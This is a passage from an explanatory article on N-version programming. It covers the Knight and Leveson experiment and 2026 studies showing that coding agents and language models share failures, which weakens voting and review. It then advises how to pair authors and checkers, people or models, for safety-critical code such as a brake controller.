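Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer remembered only one of these cases. Programmers from different universities still made the same mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several faults that other programs shared.

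The experiment used students and one small program, so its exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised it. Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about the work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In the original paper, they had claimed only that the method may be less reliable than theory predicts, not that it never works.

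### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests, and 27 of those programs never failed on the next million. At least two of the other 21 programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

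In the most common shared mistake, many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle that contains them has a radius of 5, but the circle through them has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly determine that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agents. Among pairs of programs in different languages that had both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

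Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 per million for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of all the failures, so much of the improvement came from outvoting it. Ron and colleagues also report that 68% of the groups never failed, but most of those groups contained at least two programs that never failed on their own.

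Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 contest problems in five languages. Voting among three programs achieved only 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all three programs came from the same model, the figure fell to 27%. The best pair of models did slightly worse than the better model in that pair did alone.

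Changing the model mattered most, changing the programming language mattered less, and changing the instructions hardly mattered. Telling a model to act as an independent reviewer therefore probably does not make it independent. The programs also shared more failures on unusual inputs, such as the largest values the problem allowed, and many accidents begin with an unusual situation.

The twelve models did not include the strongest of 2026, and the tasks were contest problems rather than safety-critical software such as brake controllers. Nogueira and colleagues argue that real software would probably show less independence, because its specifications are less precise. That seems plausible, though nobody appears to have measured it for safety-critical code.

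### Choosing an author and a checker

Shared mistakes weaken a review just as they weaken a vote. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes and the checker normally misses one in ten, so ten get through. If the checker shares the misunderstanding behind 20 of the mistakes, it misses all 20 plus the usual one in ten of the other 80, so 28 get through.

The table compares some combinations of author and checker.

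| Who writes the code | Who or what checks it | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A model | The same model in the same conversation | Its tests often repeat the mistakes in the code |
| A model | The same model in a new conversation, without seeing the code | Its tests catch more faults but still miss most of the hard ones |
| A model | A different model, without seeing the code | Probably fewer shared mistakes, but far from independent |
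| A model | An analysis tool or verifier | Dependable for the properties it checks, but no help if the specification is wrong |
| A model | An engineer who decides the expected results before seeing the code | Probably the best protection against a model's misreading, though experiments have not measured it |
| A person | A model | A useful additional check that can find faults people missed |

For a brake controller, the evidence supports combining these methods. An engineer who has not seen the code decides how the controller should behave in each situation and writes the most important tests. A model writes the code without access to those tests. Qualified tools then measure coverage and check for rule violations, and a model from another company looks for problems the earlier steps missed. One named engineer is responsible for the complete system, including any parts without a clear owner.

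People and models can still misread the same sentence, and they may find the same parts of a problem hard. Both the students of the 1980s and the agents of 2026 made mistakes with geometry. The easiest protection is to rewrite an ambiguous requirement before anyone uses it. For example, "The software shall never start braking while the radar is not working" makes the mistake in the braking code much less likely.
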